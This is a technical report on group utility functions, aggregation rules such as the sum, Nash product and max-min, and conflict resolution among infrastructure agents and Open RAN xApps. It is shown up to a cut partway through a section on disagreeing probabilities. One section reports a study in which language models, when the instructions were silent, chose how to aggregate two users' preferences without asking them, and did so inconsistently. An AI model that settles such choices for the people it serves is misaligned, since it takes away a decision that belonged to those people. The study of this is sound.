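# Group utility functions and joint decisions by autonomous agents that manage shared infrastructure

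## What a group utility function is

A group utility function assigns a number to each combination of actions by several agents, measuring how good the result is for the group as a whole. One is needed when several programs, each with its own objective, control the same infrastructure, such as a power grid, a mobile network, or a cloud service. Work on the subject draws on multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies interacting programs, and on social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision.

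A mobile network operator can divide its network into slices, which are shares of capacity reserved for particular kinds of traffic. One agent, the slice agent, monitors the delay, or latency, of the traffic in a slice and enlarges the slice when the delay grows. Another, the efficiency agent, saves energy by cutting capacity the network could do without. In the experiments of *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), a study of agents that run the radio part of an open mobile network, the main source of conflict was that the efficiency agent kept trying to cut capacity below what the slice agent's quota required. Both agents were working as designed, but they had no common standard for how much delay a given saving is worth.

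### Agents, utilities and joint actions

In this report, an agent is a program that observes a system, chooses actions and carries them out without anyone approving each step. The essay *Multi-Agent Systems* describes the traditional design as a cycle in which the agent acts, observes how its surroundings change, updates its beliefs and decides what to do next. Some agents decide by logical reasoning, while others maximise a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

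With several agents, the outcome depends on what all of them do. Each agent i has a set of available actions Aᵢ. A joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) picks one action for every agent, and the set of all joint actions is the product A₁ × … × Aₙ. Agent i's utility uᵢ(a) depends on the whole joint action, so the slice agent's latency can rise even if it makes no mistakes. A group utility function W also takes the whole joint action and returns a single number, W(a).

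An engineer may define W directly from something measurable, such as the number of customers without electricity, or compute it from the agents' own utilities. In the second case, W(a) = F(u₁(a), …, uₙ(a)), where F is an aggregation rule, a method that turns the agents' utilities, rankings or judgements into one for the group. Defining W directly avoids comparing one agent's utilities with another's, but someone must still choose the measurement.

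Designers also have to choose whether to apply the utility function to the outcome on each occasion or to the average outcome. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), a survey of agents that pursue several objectives at once, distinguishes the two. Suppose latency is 10 milliseconds half the time and 50 the other half, and a user gets utility 1 whenever it stays below 40 and 0 otherwise. The average latency is 30 milliseconds, so the utility of the average is 1, but the average of the utilities is only 0.5. Using the average outcome suits a monthly energy bill, but not a remote-controlled crane, where every moment of high latency matters.

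An example shows how these notions differ. Three agents must choose the transmission power of one radio cell, the area that a single antenna serves. The latency agent tries to keep delays short, the throughput agent tries to increase the amount of data the cell carries, and the energy agent tries to keep energy consumption low. Each row gives the three agents' utilities for one power setting, using invented numbers.

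| Power setting | Latency agent | Throughput agent | Energy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Low | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If each agent proposes a setting, there are 27 possible combinations of proposals, but the cell can run at only one power at a time, so a group utility function has just three outcomes to rank. The latency and throughput agents do best at High, the energy agent does best at Low, and Medium is better than each of the other settings for at least one agent, so none of the three can be ruled out outright. Different formulas for combining the table's rows select different settings.

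### Measure, goal and procedure

People often use "the agents' objective" to mean any of three things. The group utility function is the group's measure of a good outcome. A private utility is the function that a single agent maximises, which may differ from the group's. The decision procedure, such as a vote, a negotiation or an order from a controller, is how the agents get from their separate views to one joint action.

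In the radio cell, the agents' joint decision can differ from the setting the operator considers best for the network. The operator might consider Medium best, but give each agent a private utility that covers only its own speciality and let the agents vote. Two of the three put High first, so High wins. This happens because the operator never connected the agents or the vote to its measure of what is best for the network, even though the vote and each agent work correctly.

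Agents that agree on the measure still need a procedure for acting on it. *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (Jennings, 1992), a doctoral thesis on agents for electricity networks, gives the example of a government and a national bank that both want lower inflation, want to act together, and know this of each other. They will still not act jointly unless they can agree on a plan. Conversely, a procedure can be useful without ranking the outcomes it allows. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, an arbiter accepts or rejects the agents' proposals. It guarantees that each step is feasible and respects safety floors, but it does not guarantee an improvement in every agent's objective.

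### Why one controller cannot simply pick the best joint action

If one program could see and control everything, much of the difficulty would go away. Rădulescu and colleagues point out that a team with a single shared utility is equivalent, in theory, to one agent that chooses from all the joint actions. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with three options each have 59,049 joint actions, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Designers can often simplify the choice by using the fact that each agent directly affects only a few others, but they need to know which ones.

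The other obstacle is information. Jennings used the network of the Spanish utility Iberdrola as his test case. Its northern control centre received the status of 20,000 switches, breakers and relays at least every ten seconds and 2,000 electrical measurements every twenty seconds. Jennings argued that agents could not keep one another informed of every development, because the communication links could not carry that much information and because reasoning about everyone else's work would complicate each agent's own. A central controller would not solve this, because keeping even one program fully informed would overload the links, and the whole system would collapse if that program failed.

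Communication links carry far more today than in 1992, so the bandwidth argument is somewhat weaker, but the point about failure is as strong as it was and delay is still a problem. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, the median time to enforce a change was about 265 milliseconds. Traffic can change in that time, so an agent that relies on a report of the network is always acting on slightly old information.

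A group utility function takes the complete joint outcome as its input, though there may be no agent that can observe all of it. The designer can still use the function to evaluate outcomes, either afterwards from logs or beforehand in a simulator, while the agents themselves work from partial information and simpler goals.

### One owner, several owners, and the people who use the system

How hard it is to agree on a group utility function depends a good deal on whom the agents work for.

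When one company owns all the agents, they all serve the same interest, which Rădulescu and colleagues call team utility. The agents' goals can still conflict. The owner of the radio cell wants both short delays and a low electricity bill and has assigned these goals to different programs, but the owner has the authority to decide how much of one to give up for the other. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) describe relations with one clear principal, the party whose wishes take priority, as "vertical" problems, where the main task is to make the program do what the principal intends.

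With several owners, there is no such authority. Two operators may share a mast, or a grid company may depend on batteries that belong to its customers. Dafoe and colleagues use "horizontal" for problems like these, in which several principals have preferences that deserve weight, and bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment become central. Most such situations mix common and conflicting interests. Both operators lose if the mast goes down, but each wants the larger share of its capacity while it is up. Installing the same software on both sides does not remove the conflict. Rădulescu and colleagues note that agents with identical utility functions still have different utilities if they receive different results. Two copies of a latency agent receive different results when they serve different customers.

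Users of the infrastructure may own none of the agents and have no agent acting for them. A household in a blackout, for example, has a stake in the order in which the grid company restores its lines. To account for that stake, someone has to adopt what Dafoe and colleagues call the planner perspective and aim at some notion of welfare for the whole population. Rădulescu and colleagues illustrate this perspective with friends who each send an agent to help choose a shared holiday. Every friend gets the same beach, weather and bill but values them differently, and an outside observer may want the choice to be fair, "for whatever definition of fair". Rădulescu and colleagues thus leave the definition of fairness open. Infrastructure users are in a weaker position than the friends, who each have an agent in the discussion.

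The three cases can occur together. A single operator may own the cell, buy its agents from several vendors and serve a hospital along with everyone else.

### From joint responsibility to today's networks

An early version of the problem arose in electricity control rooms. Around 1990 Jennings built GRATE, a framework for groups of cooperating agents, and tested it on fault diagnosis in Iberdrola's network. When something unexpected happened, the agents stopped coordinating properly. Some continued work that another agent had already found to be pointless. Others dropped a task without telling the agent that had requested it, or waited for results that would never come.

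Jennings's remedy was joint responsibility, a set of conditions for starting joint work and a code of conduct for carrying it through. *On Being Responsible* explains it with two agents, one that drafts plans for restoring a damaged network and one that simulates a plan to see whether it would overload equipment that still works. Both have the goal of a safe plan, but that is not enough, because a user may give the simulator an urgent job. If the simulator then drops the check without telling the planner, the planner will wait indefinitely.

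Under joint responsibility, the agents first recognise that they need one another, form a group in which every member can contribute, and accept the need for a common plan and the code of conduct. Each agent then does its part until it finds a reason to stop. The goal may already be met, be impossible or have lost its purpose. The plan may no longer lead to the goal, may contain a step that no agent can execute, or may have broken down because an agent did not do what it had agreed to. An agent that discovers any of these must stop, reassess, and tell the others why it stopped.

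Jennings implemented the model in a successor system, GRATE\*, and tested it with three agents: one analysed alarms, one identified the blacked-out area and one monitored the network. He compared this "responsible" group with two others. In the "implicit" group, agents passed on information they believed useful but made no joint commitments. The "selfish" group made the same kind of joint plans as the responsible group, but an agent that discovered a problem stopped work without telling the others. Jennings measured each group's wasted effort, the total time its agents kept working after an event had made their work useless. As the chance of trouble rose, the responsible group wasted markedly less effort than the other two. But it started joint work later than the implicit group, at time 19 when messages took one time unit and at 131 when they took fifteen. The implicit group started at 7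 in both cases.

The experiment is narrow, with three agents, a single task and simulated stand-ins for Iberdrola's real programs, but it shows the difference between measure, goal and procedure in working software. The experimenter measured wasted effort, which no agent calculated. Each agent had its own priorities for the tasks on its schedule. The procedure was a round of proposals in which an organiser suggested a time for each step and the agent concerned accepted it or suggested another. GRATE\* had no group utility function. The group's goal was to find the fault, but the agents had no common number for weighing a quick, rough diagnosis against a slow, precise one.

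That probably mattered little to Iberdrola, because its agents had one owner and broadly one aim, and people made the difficult trade-offs. From the start of 1994 the company ran a related system in its northern control room, with seven agents on five computers. The agents diagnosed faults and drafted restoration plans, which the engineers could alter.

Open mobile networks have changed both conditions. Operators can install control programs from different vendors. Programs that tune the network within about a second are called xApps, and slower ones are called rApps. These programs act on the network directly, and their makers may never have agreed on a code of conduct. Some newer agents are LLM agents, which use a large language model to choose their actions. Their designers usually state the goal in prose, so there may be no explicit utility function to combine with those of other agents.

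### What is still open

Nobody has found a group utility function that suits every case. One reason is that the choice of agents already gives some interests more weight than others. In the radio cell, the latency and throughput agents both represent quality of service, and both put High first. If the designer had merged them into one service agent, the split would have been one against one instead of two against one, with no change in the network or its users. A designer could also add an agent for emergency calls.

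The next difficulty is comparing utilities between agents. The energy agent's 0.7 and the throughput agent's 0.6 are on the same scale in the table only because someone wrote them that way. Doubling all the energy agent's numbers would not change its preferences, but it could change which setting has the highest total.

*Multi-Agent Systems* assigns choices among ethical values to the societies that use the systems, and leaves it to communities of use, policy-making organisations and governments to set the norms. But people may find it hard to state what they want in the form a program needs. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a patient who must weigh the chance of a cure against side effects and cannot write down an exact formula for every possible trade-off. They suggest computing a set of options that contains a best one for every utility function the person might plausibly have, and letting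 the person choose. That suits decisions such as a medical treatment or a grid company's plan for the next ten years. A program that adjusts a radio cell every second has no time to ask a person to choose, so somebody has to settle the trade-off beforehand, for situations that have not yet come up.

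## Choosing a scale and a formula for the agents' utilities

The choice of aggregation rule can determine the outcome even when nobody disputes the agents' utilities. Three especially common rules are the sum, which adds the utilities; the Nash product, which multiplies them; and the max-min rule, which picks the option whose worst-off agent does best. In the radio cell, each rule picks a different power setting.

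| Rule | High | Medium | Low | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | High |
| Nash product | 0.09 | 0.216 | 0.21 | Medium |
| Max-min (lowest utility) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Low |

*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) deals with a similar conflict in mobile networks, between two xApps that both control a cell's transmission power. One lowers it to save energy and the other raises it to improve coverage, so the network's controller has to choose a value before any command reaches the antenna.

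### What each formula rewards

The sum, W(a) = u₁(a) + … + uₙ(a), picks High because moving there from Medium raises the latency and throughput agents' combined utility by 0.4 and lowers the energy agent's by only 0.3. The sum works best when all the utilities are amounts of the same thing, such as money, and one agent's gain can make up for another's loss. The economist John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum from assumptions about rational choice under risk. The sum's usual failure is that it disadvantages whoever is expensive to serve. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, mention ride-hailing, where minimising the total cost can leave people in remote areas with disproportionately long waits.

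The Nash product is W(a) = (u₁(a) − d₁) × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ), where dᵢ is agent i's fallback, the utility it gets if the agents reach no agreement. In the table every fallback is zero. The product depends on proportional changes in utility, so the same increase counts for more when it goes to an agent that has little. Moving from High to Medium multiplies the energy agent's utility by four, while the other two keep nine tenths and two thirds of theirs, so the product rises. The rule is suitable when nobody knows how to compare the agents' scales. Its weakness is that it gives each agent a hidden veto. If High gave the energy agent zero utility, the product would be zero however well the others did.

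The max-min rule, W(a) = min(u₁(a), …, uₙ(a)), suits essential services, where one very bad result outweighs many good ones. W depends only on the lowest utility, so the rule ranks Low above Medium. Moving from Medium to Low raises the lowest utility by 0.1 but reduces the latency agent's utility by 0.4.

Some engineers optimise a measure of inequality instead, which can leave every agent worse off. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an outcome that costs two agents 1 and 2 with one that costs each of them 3. The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is zero when the costs are equal, so a controller that minimised it would choose the second outcome, which is worse for both.

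### What depends on the scale

The agents' scales in the radio cell are arbitrary. The next table shows what each rule chooses after three changes. In the row with the new fallback, all the rules use gains above the fallback.

| Numbers used | Sum | Nash product | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | High | Medium | Low |
| Energy agent's utilities times four | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Fallback of 0.3 for the energy agent | High | Low | Low |
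| Each agent rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | High | all tied | all tied |

Multiplying the energy agent's utilities by four gives 0.4, 1.6 and 2.8. The sums become 2.3 for High, 3.1 for Medium and 3.9 for Low, so Low now leads. The Nash products become 0.36, 0.864 and 0.84. Each is four times its old value, so Medium still leads. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) explains this for two agents by representing each outcome as a rectangle whose width is one agent's utility and whose height is the other's. Stretching an axis multiplies every area by the same factor, so the largest rectangle stays the largest.

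The scale can also distort evaluations. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, tripled one player's payoffs in a two-player game. This gave neither player a reason to act differently, but the ratio of the best attainable total payoff to the total the players reached on their own rose from 1.5 to 1.625. The same ratio calculated with Nash products stayed at 2.25.

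The Nash product does depend on the fallback. Suppose the energy agent would get 0.3 without an agreement, while the other two would still get nothing. Its gains are then −0.2 at High, 0.1 at Medium and 0.4 at Low. High is ruled out because the energy agent would do better by refusing. Medium scores 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.054 and Low scores 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12, so Low wins. High still has the largest sum, since subtracting 0.3 from every option doesn't change their order.

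Somebody therefore has to define what "no agreement" means. Hall and colleagues suggest benchmarks that engineers usually already have, such as no service, minimal service or performance during a failure. For road traffic, Shilov and colleagues use the delays drivers face without any control. The present state is a cautious benchmark. If the cell stays at Medium whenever the agents disagree, it never leaves that setting, because High makes the energy agent worse off and Low makes the latency agent worse off.

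A common remedy for arbitrary scales is to rescale each agent's utilities so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. In the radio cell, every setting is the worst, or equal worst, for some agent, so every product and every minimum becomes zero and those two rules can no longer rank the settings. The sum still picks High, but its choice now depends on options that nobody would want. For example, a faulty setting might give the three agents 0, 0 and 0.6, which is worse for each of them than Low. Including it widens the range of the latency and throughput utilities and so shrinks their rescaled differences between the real settings. The sums become 2.00 for High, 2.07 for Medium and 2.17 for Low, so the rule now picks Low. Hall and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a different example and warn that it leaves the ranking open to manipulation.

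### Which comparisons can a designer justify?

Shilov et al. and Hall et al. both argue that the designer should first establish what can be compared between agents, then choose the formula on that basis. Results from social choice theory considerably narrow the choice of formulas under a few basic conditions, such as ranking one option above another when every agent prefers it.

| What the designer can compare between agents | Formula |
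|---|---|
| Sizes of gains and losses | Sum, with or without weights |
| Only who is worse off | Max-min |
| Nothing, but each agent has a known benchmark | Nash product of gains over the benchmark |
| Both levels and sizes of gains | Average plus a term for inequality |

The last row allows a blend. In the radio cell, a designer could weight the lowest utility by γ and the average by 1 − γ. High then scores highest when γ is below 0.1, Medium when it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and Low when it is above 0.25. The blend is flexible, but someone has to choose γ, and blending requires the strongest assumptions about the comparability of the agents' utilities.

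Hall and colleagues apply the guide to owners of solar panels on a grid that cannot carry everything they generate. If a lost kilowatt-hour costs every owner the same, the operator can minimise the total loss. If the costs differ and the operator cannot check them, it should maximise the Nash product. If the operator can tell only who suffers most, it should minimise the largest loss.

These rules can treat people very differently. Suppose two homes could supply 10 and 2 kilowatts through a line that carries 6. Every split that fills the line has the same total loss of 6 kilowatts, so minimising the sum does not favour any of them. Minimising the largest loss cuts 4 kilowatts from the larger home and 2 from the smaller, which leaves the smaller home supplying nothing. Maximising the Nash product of the power supplied cuts all 6 from the larger home. A max-min rule does the same if it is applied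 to power supplied instead of power lost, so an instruction to protect the worst-off is incomplete until it specifies what to measure.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) places the Nash product between the sum and the max-min rule, as a balance of efficiency and fairness. It adds that designers who use the product need not tune the relative scales of the objectives. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) calls it misleading to speak of a trade-off between fairness and efficiency, because a trade-off already assumes that utilities are comparable. The radio cell supports that caution, since the product picks the middle setting with one fallback and the lowest setting with another. A designer who wants a compromise therefore cannot rely on the product to provide it.

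### Who sets the weights

Weights let some agents count for more. In a sum they multiply the utilities, and in a Nash product they are exponents. With the other two agents at weight 1, the weighted sum picks High until the energy agent's weight reaches 4/3 and Low above that. Medium can tie but never wins outright. The Nash product picks Medium while the energy agent's exponent is between about 0.37 and 1.05, so doubling the exponent from 1 to 2 moves the choice to Low. Multiplying the agent's utilities by four did not change the choice. This is useful because an agent can gain influence over a Nash product only through an explicit weight, not through the units of its utilities.

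The justification for a weight has to come from outside the formula. Shilov and colleagues give the example of irrigation, where farmers hold water rights but a regulator cannot tell what water is worth to each of them. If farmer i holds rights cᵢ and receives xᵢ units of water worth qᵢ each, the weighted product multiplies the terms (qᵢxᵢ)^cᵢ for all farmers. The unknown values qᵢ multiply the score of every allocation by the same factor, so they don't affect the choice. The best allocation gives each farmer a share of the water equal to their share of the rights, a rule that many places already use. Hall and colleagues list other possible grounds for weights, including investment, priority of access and the number of people an agent represents.

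Equal weights need a justification too. The sum, the Nash product and the max-min rule all pick Low if the designer merges the latency and throughput agents into one service agent whose utility is the average of theirs. The people who build the system usually make such decisions. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) relays the concern that developers' values may differ from those of the other people affected.

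### Service targets and strict priorities

Engineers often have targets but no comparable utilities. For example, a contract may set a maximum delay without putting a value on further improvement. The natural rule is then to meet as many targets as possible. With targets of 0.8 for the latency agent, 0.6 for the throughput agent and 0.4 for the energy agent, Medium meets all three, while High misses the energy target and Low misses the latency target.

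People can check a count of the targets met, and the count stays the same if an agent's utilities and its target are multiplied by the same number. But when a utility is close to its target, a small change in the target can change the result. If the energy target rises from 0.4 to 0.45, every setting meets two targets and they all tie. The count also doesn't reflect how far a utility exceeds its target. A fourth setting worth 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5 to the three agents would be better for all of them than Medium, yet both would have the same count. Whoever sets an agent's target can also raise it to gain influence, much as an agent can gain from false reports.

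A strict priority order serves the most important agent first and uses the others only to break ties. With latency or throughput first, the cell runs at High, and with energy first it runs at Low. No agent ranks Medium first, so no order selects it. Strict priority is quick, needs no comparison of utilities, can be enforced by an arbiter and makes sense for emergency calls. But the smallest gain for the top agent outweighs any loss to lower-priority agents. Combining priorities with targets softens this. If the operator first keeps the settings that meet the latency target, then those that also meet the throughput target, and picks the best remaining one for energy, the cell runs at Medium.

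### Settling conflicts between xApps

Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz have applied several of these rules to open mobile networks. They cite a study in which throughput fell by about half when an energy-saving xApp and a throughput xApp ran together.

*Conflict Management in the Near-RT-RIC of Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2023) proposes a controller that steps in when a performance measure falls below its target. The controller finds the setting that changed most recently and the xApps it affects, then requests from each xApp a range of values and a prediction of its performance at each candidate value. It converts the predictions to a common scale, calculates a group score for each candidate and applies the value with the best score.

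For xApps of equal standing, the group score is the Nash product. When the operator wants to favour one xApp, the controller switches to what Wadud and colleagues call the Eisenberg-Galle solution. The usual Eisenberg–Gale formula maximises the sum of wᵢ log uᵢ, which amounts to a weighted Nash product. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) uses this form to weight people by their contributions. Wadud and colleagues print a weighted sum without the logarithm, Σ wᵢuᵢ, so the result depends on the scale of each xApp's utilities. Switching to this formula from the Nash product changes the rule as well as the weights. Even with equal weights, it would pick High in the radio cell, while the version with logarithms would pick Medium.

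A year later the same researchers observed that both formulas could leave xApps short of their service targets. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *QACM*, therefore built the targets into the score. Their method, short for QoS-aware conflict mitigation (QoS is quality of service), picks the value that minimises

1000 × Σ wᵢdᵢ − (Σ sᵢ)²,

where dᵢ is the amount by which xApp i misses its target, and sᵢ is 1 if it meets the target and 0 if not. With equal weights and the targets above, Medium scores −9 in the radio cell and the other two settings score 96 each. The factor of 1,000 means that the size of the shortfalls usually decides the result. The number of targets met matters mainly when the shortfalls are tiny.

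The case studies used five model xApps whose performance followed bell-shaped curves. In the simplest case, one xApp's preferred value for a parameter was 18 and another's was 25. With equal weights, QACM set the parameter to about 27 and met both targets, while the Nash product set it to about 23 and met one. When three xApps competed over a second parameter, QACM met two targets and the Nash product met one. With a fourth xApp in that conflict, QACM met three and the Nash product met two. QACM also did better than the weighted sum in most of the cases with priorities, though in one of them both methods met two targets and differed only in how far the third xApp fell short.

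These results make QACM look somewhat better than it is, because it optimises for meeting targets and the Nash product ignores them. The choice of 27 also shows the weakness of targets. When the weights changed to 0.7 and 0.3, QACM chose about 25, which also met both targets. If each curve falls steadily on either side of its peak, 25 is better than 27 for both xApps, but the two values get the same score.

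The scale is another problem with the comparison. Wadud and colleagues expressed utilities as z-scores, the distance from the average in standard deviations, so below-average performance is negative. Two negative numbers have a positive product, so the Nash product can be high at a value where two xApps both do badly. That may be why, in the conflict among three xApps, maximizing the Nash product gave −45, the value one of them requested, while the other two had requested 0 and 20. A fair test would have measured each xApp's utility as a gain over a fallback.

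The researchers also simulated two base stations and ten moving phones for ten minutes. An energy-saving xApp had cut the transmission power from 40 dBm (about 10 watts) to 6 dBm (about 4 milliwatts), and throughput dropped below its target of 9.5 gigabits per second. The energy limit was 25 watt-hours.

| Method | Power chosen | Throughput against target | Energy use against limit |
|---|---|---|---|
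| Nash product | 6 dBm | 39% below | 142% below |
| QACM, equal weights | 15 dBm | 3% below | at the limit |
| QACM, weight 0.9 on throughput | 16 dBm | 3% above | 5% above |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.9 on throughput | 40 dBm | 200% above | 256% above |

Energy use cannot be 142% below a limit, so the percentages probably refer to the normalised scores. Every method met exactly one of the two targets, but QACM had the advantage of coming close to the other. That may well be worth more to an operator than one would think from the number of targets met.

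This assumes that an xApp can predict its own performance at settings it has not tried. In the simulation, the xApps were simple functions with no real network controller, and Wadud and colleagues say that prediction in a live network would need better models. Testing on real equipment is difficult. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) point out in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* that most xApps are not open source and that the Nash and Eisenberg-Galle methods become complex as networks grow. Twenty xApps that share five parameters give about 10,000 combinations to check in each control interval. Physical tests are still small. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) used five phones over the air, compared with one and three in the closest earlier work.

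Recent papers also address whether a controller should intervene at all. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) weighs the benefit of intervening against the operational overhead. In a network simulation, the method of *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) intervened 30% less often than a fixed priority rule and still improved the performance measures involved.

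### Who may choose the rule

In the xApp studies, the designers chose the formula and the operator set the weights. An LLM agent can end up choosing the formula because nobody specified one. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested what GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus do in that situation.

Each task gave a model two users' ratings of five options and asked for one joint recommendation. In one case the users rated option C at 1 and 9 and option D at 4 and 4, so summing the ratings favours C while the max-min rule favours D. Du built 600 conflicts of this kind from invented ratings and another 600 from real film ratings, and added 800 control cases in which the two rules agreed. Every case came in three versions. One didn't specify who should decide how to combine the ratings, one reserved that decision for the users, and one left it to the model. Du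 collected 18,000 responses.

When the instructions did not say who should choose the rule, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of the conflicts, thereby choosing a rule without asking the users. When the users had reserved the choice, the models almost never recommended a single option, and nearly always explained which rule led to which option and asked the users to choose. When the instructions left the choice to the models, they recommended an option every time. If both users had the same favourite, the models recommended it in 83% to 100% of cases even when the users had reserved the choice of rule, so they had not simply become reluctant to answer.

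The models' choices were much less predictable. The table shows the share of recommendations that matched the sum, and almost all the others matched the max-min rule.

| Ratings and instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, nothing said | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Invented, model decides | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Films, nothing said | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
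| Films, model decides | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

When told which rule to use, the models gave the correct answer in all 1,500 trials. But when Du repeated the same request without naming a rule, the recommendation changed in 8% of cases for GPT, 20% for Claude and 10% for Qwen.

An operator who asks such a model to balance the agents' interests therefore cannot count on getting the same decision from another model, or from the same model if asked again. Telling the model which rule to use removes most of that uncertainty in tasks like Du's, where two people rate a few options on a scale assumed to mean the same for both. In a radio cell, someone also has to supply the scales, fallbacks and weights that the rule requires.

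## What the theorems on aggregation allow

Even a precisely specified aggregation rule can reject a plan that every agent wants, or rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Theorems from economics and social choice theory show which requirements a rule can meet at the same time. Which theorem applies depends on whether the agents agree on probabilities, disagree on them, or have only rankings without numbers.

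### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 covers choices whose results are uncertain. It assumes that every agent, and the group, ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes a version of the Pareto condition under which the group is indifferent between two options if every agent is, and prefers one option if some agents prefer it and the rest are indifferent. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities.

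*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the sum by comparing two coin flips. Suppose two agents each have utilities from 0 to 1, and let W(a, b) be the group's utility when agent 1 gets a and agent 2 gets b, with W(0, 0) = 0.

- One coin flip leads to (a, b) or (0, 0). The other leads to (a, 0) or (0, b).
- Agent 1 has an even chance of a or 0 in both flips, and agent 2 has an even chance of b or 0. Both agents are indifferent, so the group is too.
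- Because the group maximises expected utility, half of W(a, b) must equal half of W(a, 0) plus half of W(0, b). So W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).
- Agent 1 is indifferent between getting a for certain and having a probability a of its best result. So W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0), and likewise W(0, b) = b × W(0, 1).

The group's utility is therefore w₁a + w₂b, where the weights are W(1, 0) and W(0, 1).

Other formulas can select an option that every agent likes less than an available alternative. Suppose two districts have lost power and the operator has one mobile generator. The operator can flip a coin and send the generator to the winner, which gives one district utility 1 and the other 0, or split the supply, which wastes some of it and gives each district 0.4. Each district's agent expects 0.5 from the coin flip, so both prefer it. A max-min rule applied to the outcomes scores the coin flip at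 0 however it lands, so it selects the split. The Nash product also selects the split.

The designer could apply the max-min rule to the agents' expected utilities instead. The coin flip then scores 0.5, while sending the generator straight to either district scores 0. The group would be ranking a gamble above each of its possible results, which no expected-utility maximiser does. The theorem does not rule out either formula for choosing among settings whose effects are certain.

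### What the weights leave open

The theorem does not specify how large the weights should be, and in the radio cell the choice of setting depends on them. Raising the energy agent's weight alone can only move the choice from High to Low, but cutting the throughput agent's weight to 0.1 moves it to Medium. Weights of 2 for latency, 4/3 for throughput and 3 for energy give the three settings scores of 3.5, 3.8 and 3.9, each 3.4 above the setting's max-min score.

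The last result is to be expected. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) explains that if the agents' preferences are diverse enough, any expected-utility preference the group might have over a fixed menu fits some linear combination of their utilities. Harsanyi's theorem therefore rules out very little with three agents and three settings. It becomes a real constraint when the same weights must apply to many options.

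*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* also argues for equal weights, using options that are best for one agent and worst for all the others. If each agent's utility runs from 0 to 1, the score of such an option equals the weight of the agent it is best for, so a group that is indifferent among these options must weight the agents equally. In the radio cell, only the energy agent has such an option, Low, which is worst or equal worst for the other two agents.

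*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) reports a further objection from the economist Amartya Sen, that the weights cannot be determined independently of the utility functions. An operator that replaces its energy agent with another vendor's version may therefore have to set the weights again. Small departures from the Pareto condition matter less. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that they leave the group's utility close to a weighted sum, provided the agents and the group still maximise expected utility.

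### Does the sum ignore fairness?

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's approach gives no value to a fair chance. Suppose the generator cannot be split and the two districts are alike. With equal weights, always sending it to district 1 scores the same as flipping a coin, though only the coin flip gives district 2 any chance of getting it. A group that prefers the coin flip again ranks a gamble above both of its possible results.

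Harsanyi's defenders reply that this description of the results is incomplete, because losing a fair draw is different from being passed over. If the utilities reflect that difference, the sum can favour the coin flip. *Fairness and risk attitudes* partly accepts this reply, but points out that it leaves open how to redescribe the results and whether any redescription avoids contradictions. An operator can at least flip a coin whenever the sum is tied, since doing so doesn't lower the sum. But this doesn't help district 2 if favouring district 1 always gives a slightly higher sum. It would help to count the hours each district has already spent without power as part of the result, which a program can do.

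Whether a sum of utilities ignores inequality, as critics complain, depends on how utility relates to what people care about. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare giving two people five units of well-being each with giving one of them ten and the other none. If utility equals well-being, the sums are equal. If utility is the square root of well-being, the equal split scores 4.47 and the unequal one 3.16. A designer can therefore build concern for the worse-off into the agents' utility functions and still add them up. But an agent with square-root utility also prefers five units for certain to an even chance of ten or none, so the group cannot be averse to inequality without also being cautious about risk.

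Adding a separate equality term to the group's function avoids that link but breaks the Pareto condition. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about an AI that would act on humanity's combined wishes, warns that such a term could lead the AI to choose something that everyone rejects. The max-min rule made this kind of choice with the generator.

### When agents disagree about the chances

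Harsanyi's proof assumes that the agents agree on the probabilities, but programs with different sensors or forecasting models often won't. Suppose a plan to reroute power gives agent 1 a gain of 1 and agent 2 a loss of 1 if demand surges, and the reverse if it doesn't. The plan also lowers each agent's utility by 0.1 in either case. The figures in the table include this reduction.

| | Chance of a surge | Result if surge | Result if no surge | Expected result |
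|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | +0.9 | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| Agent 2 | 0.1 | −1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
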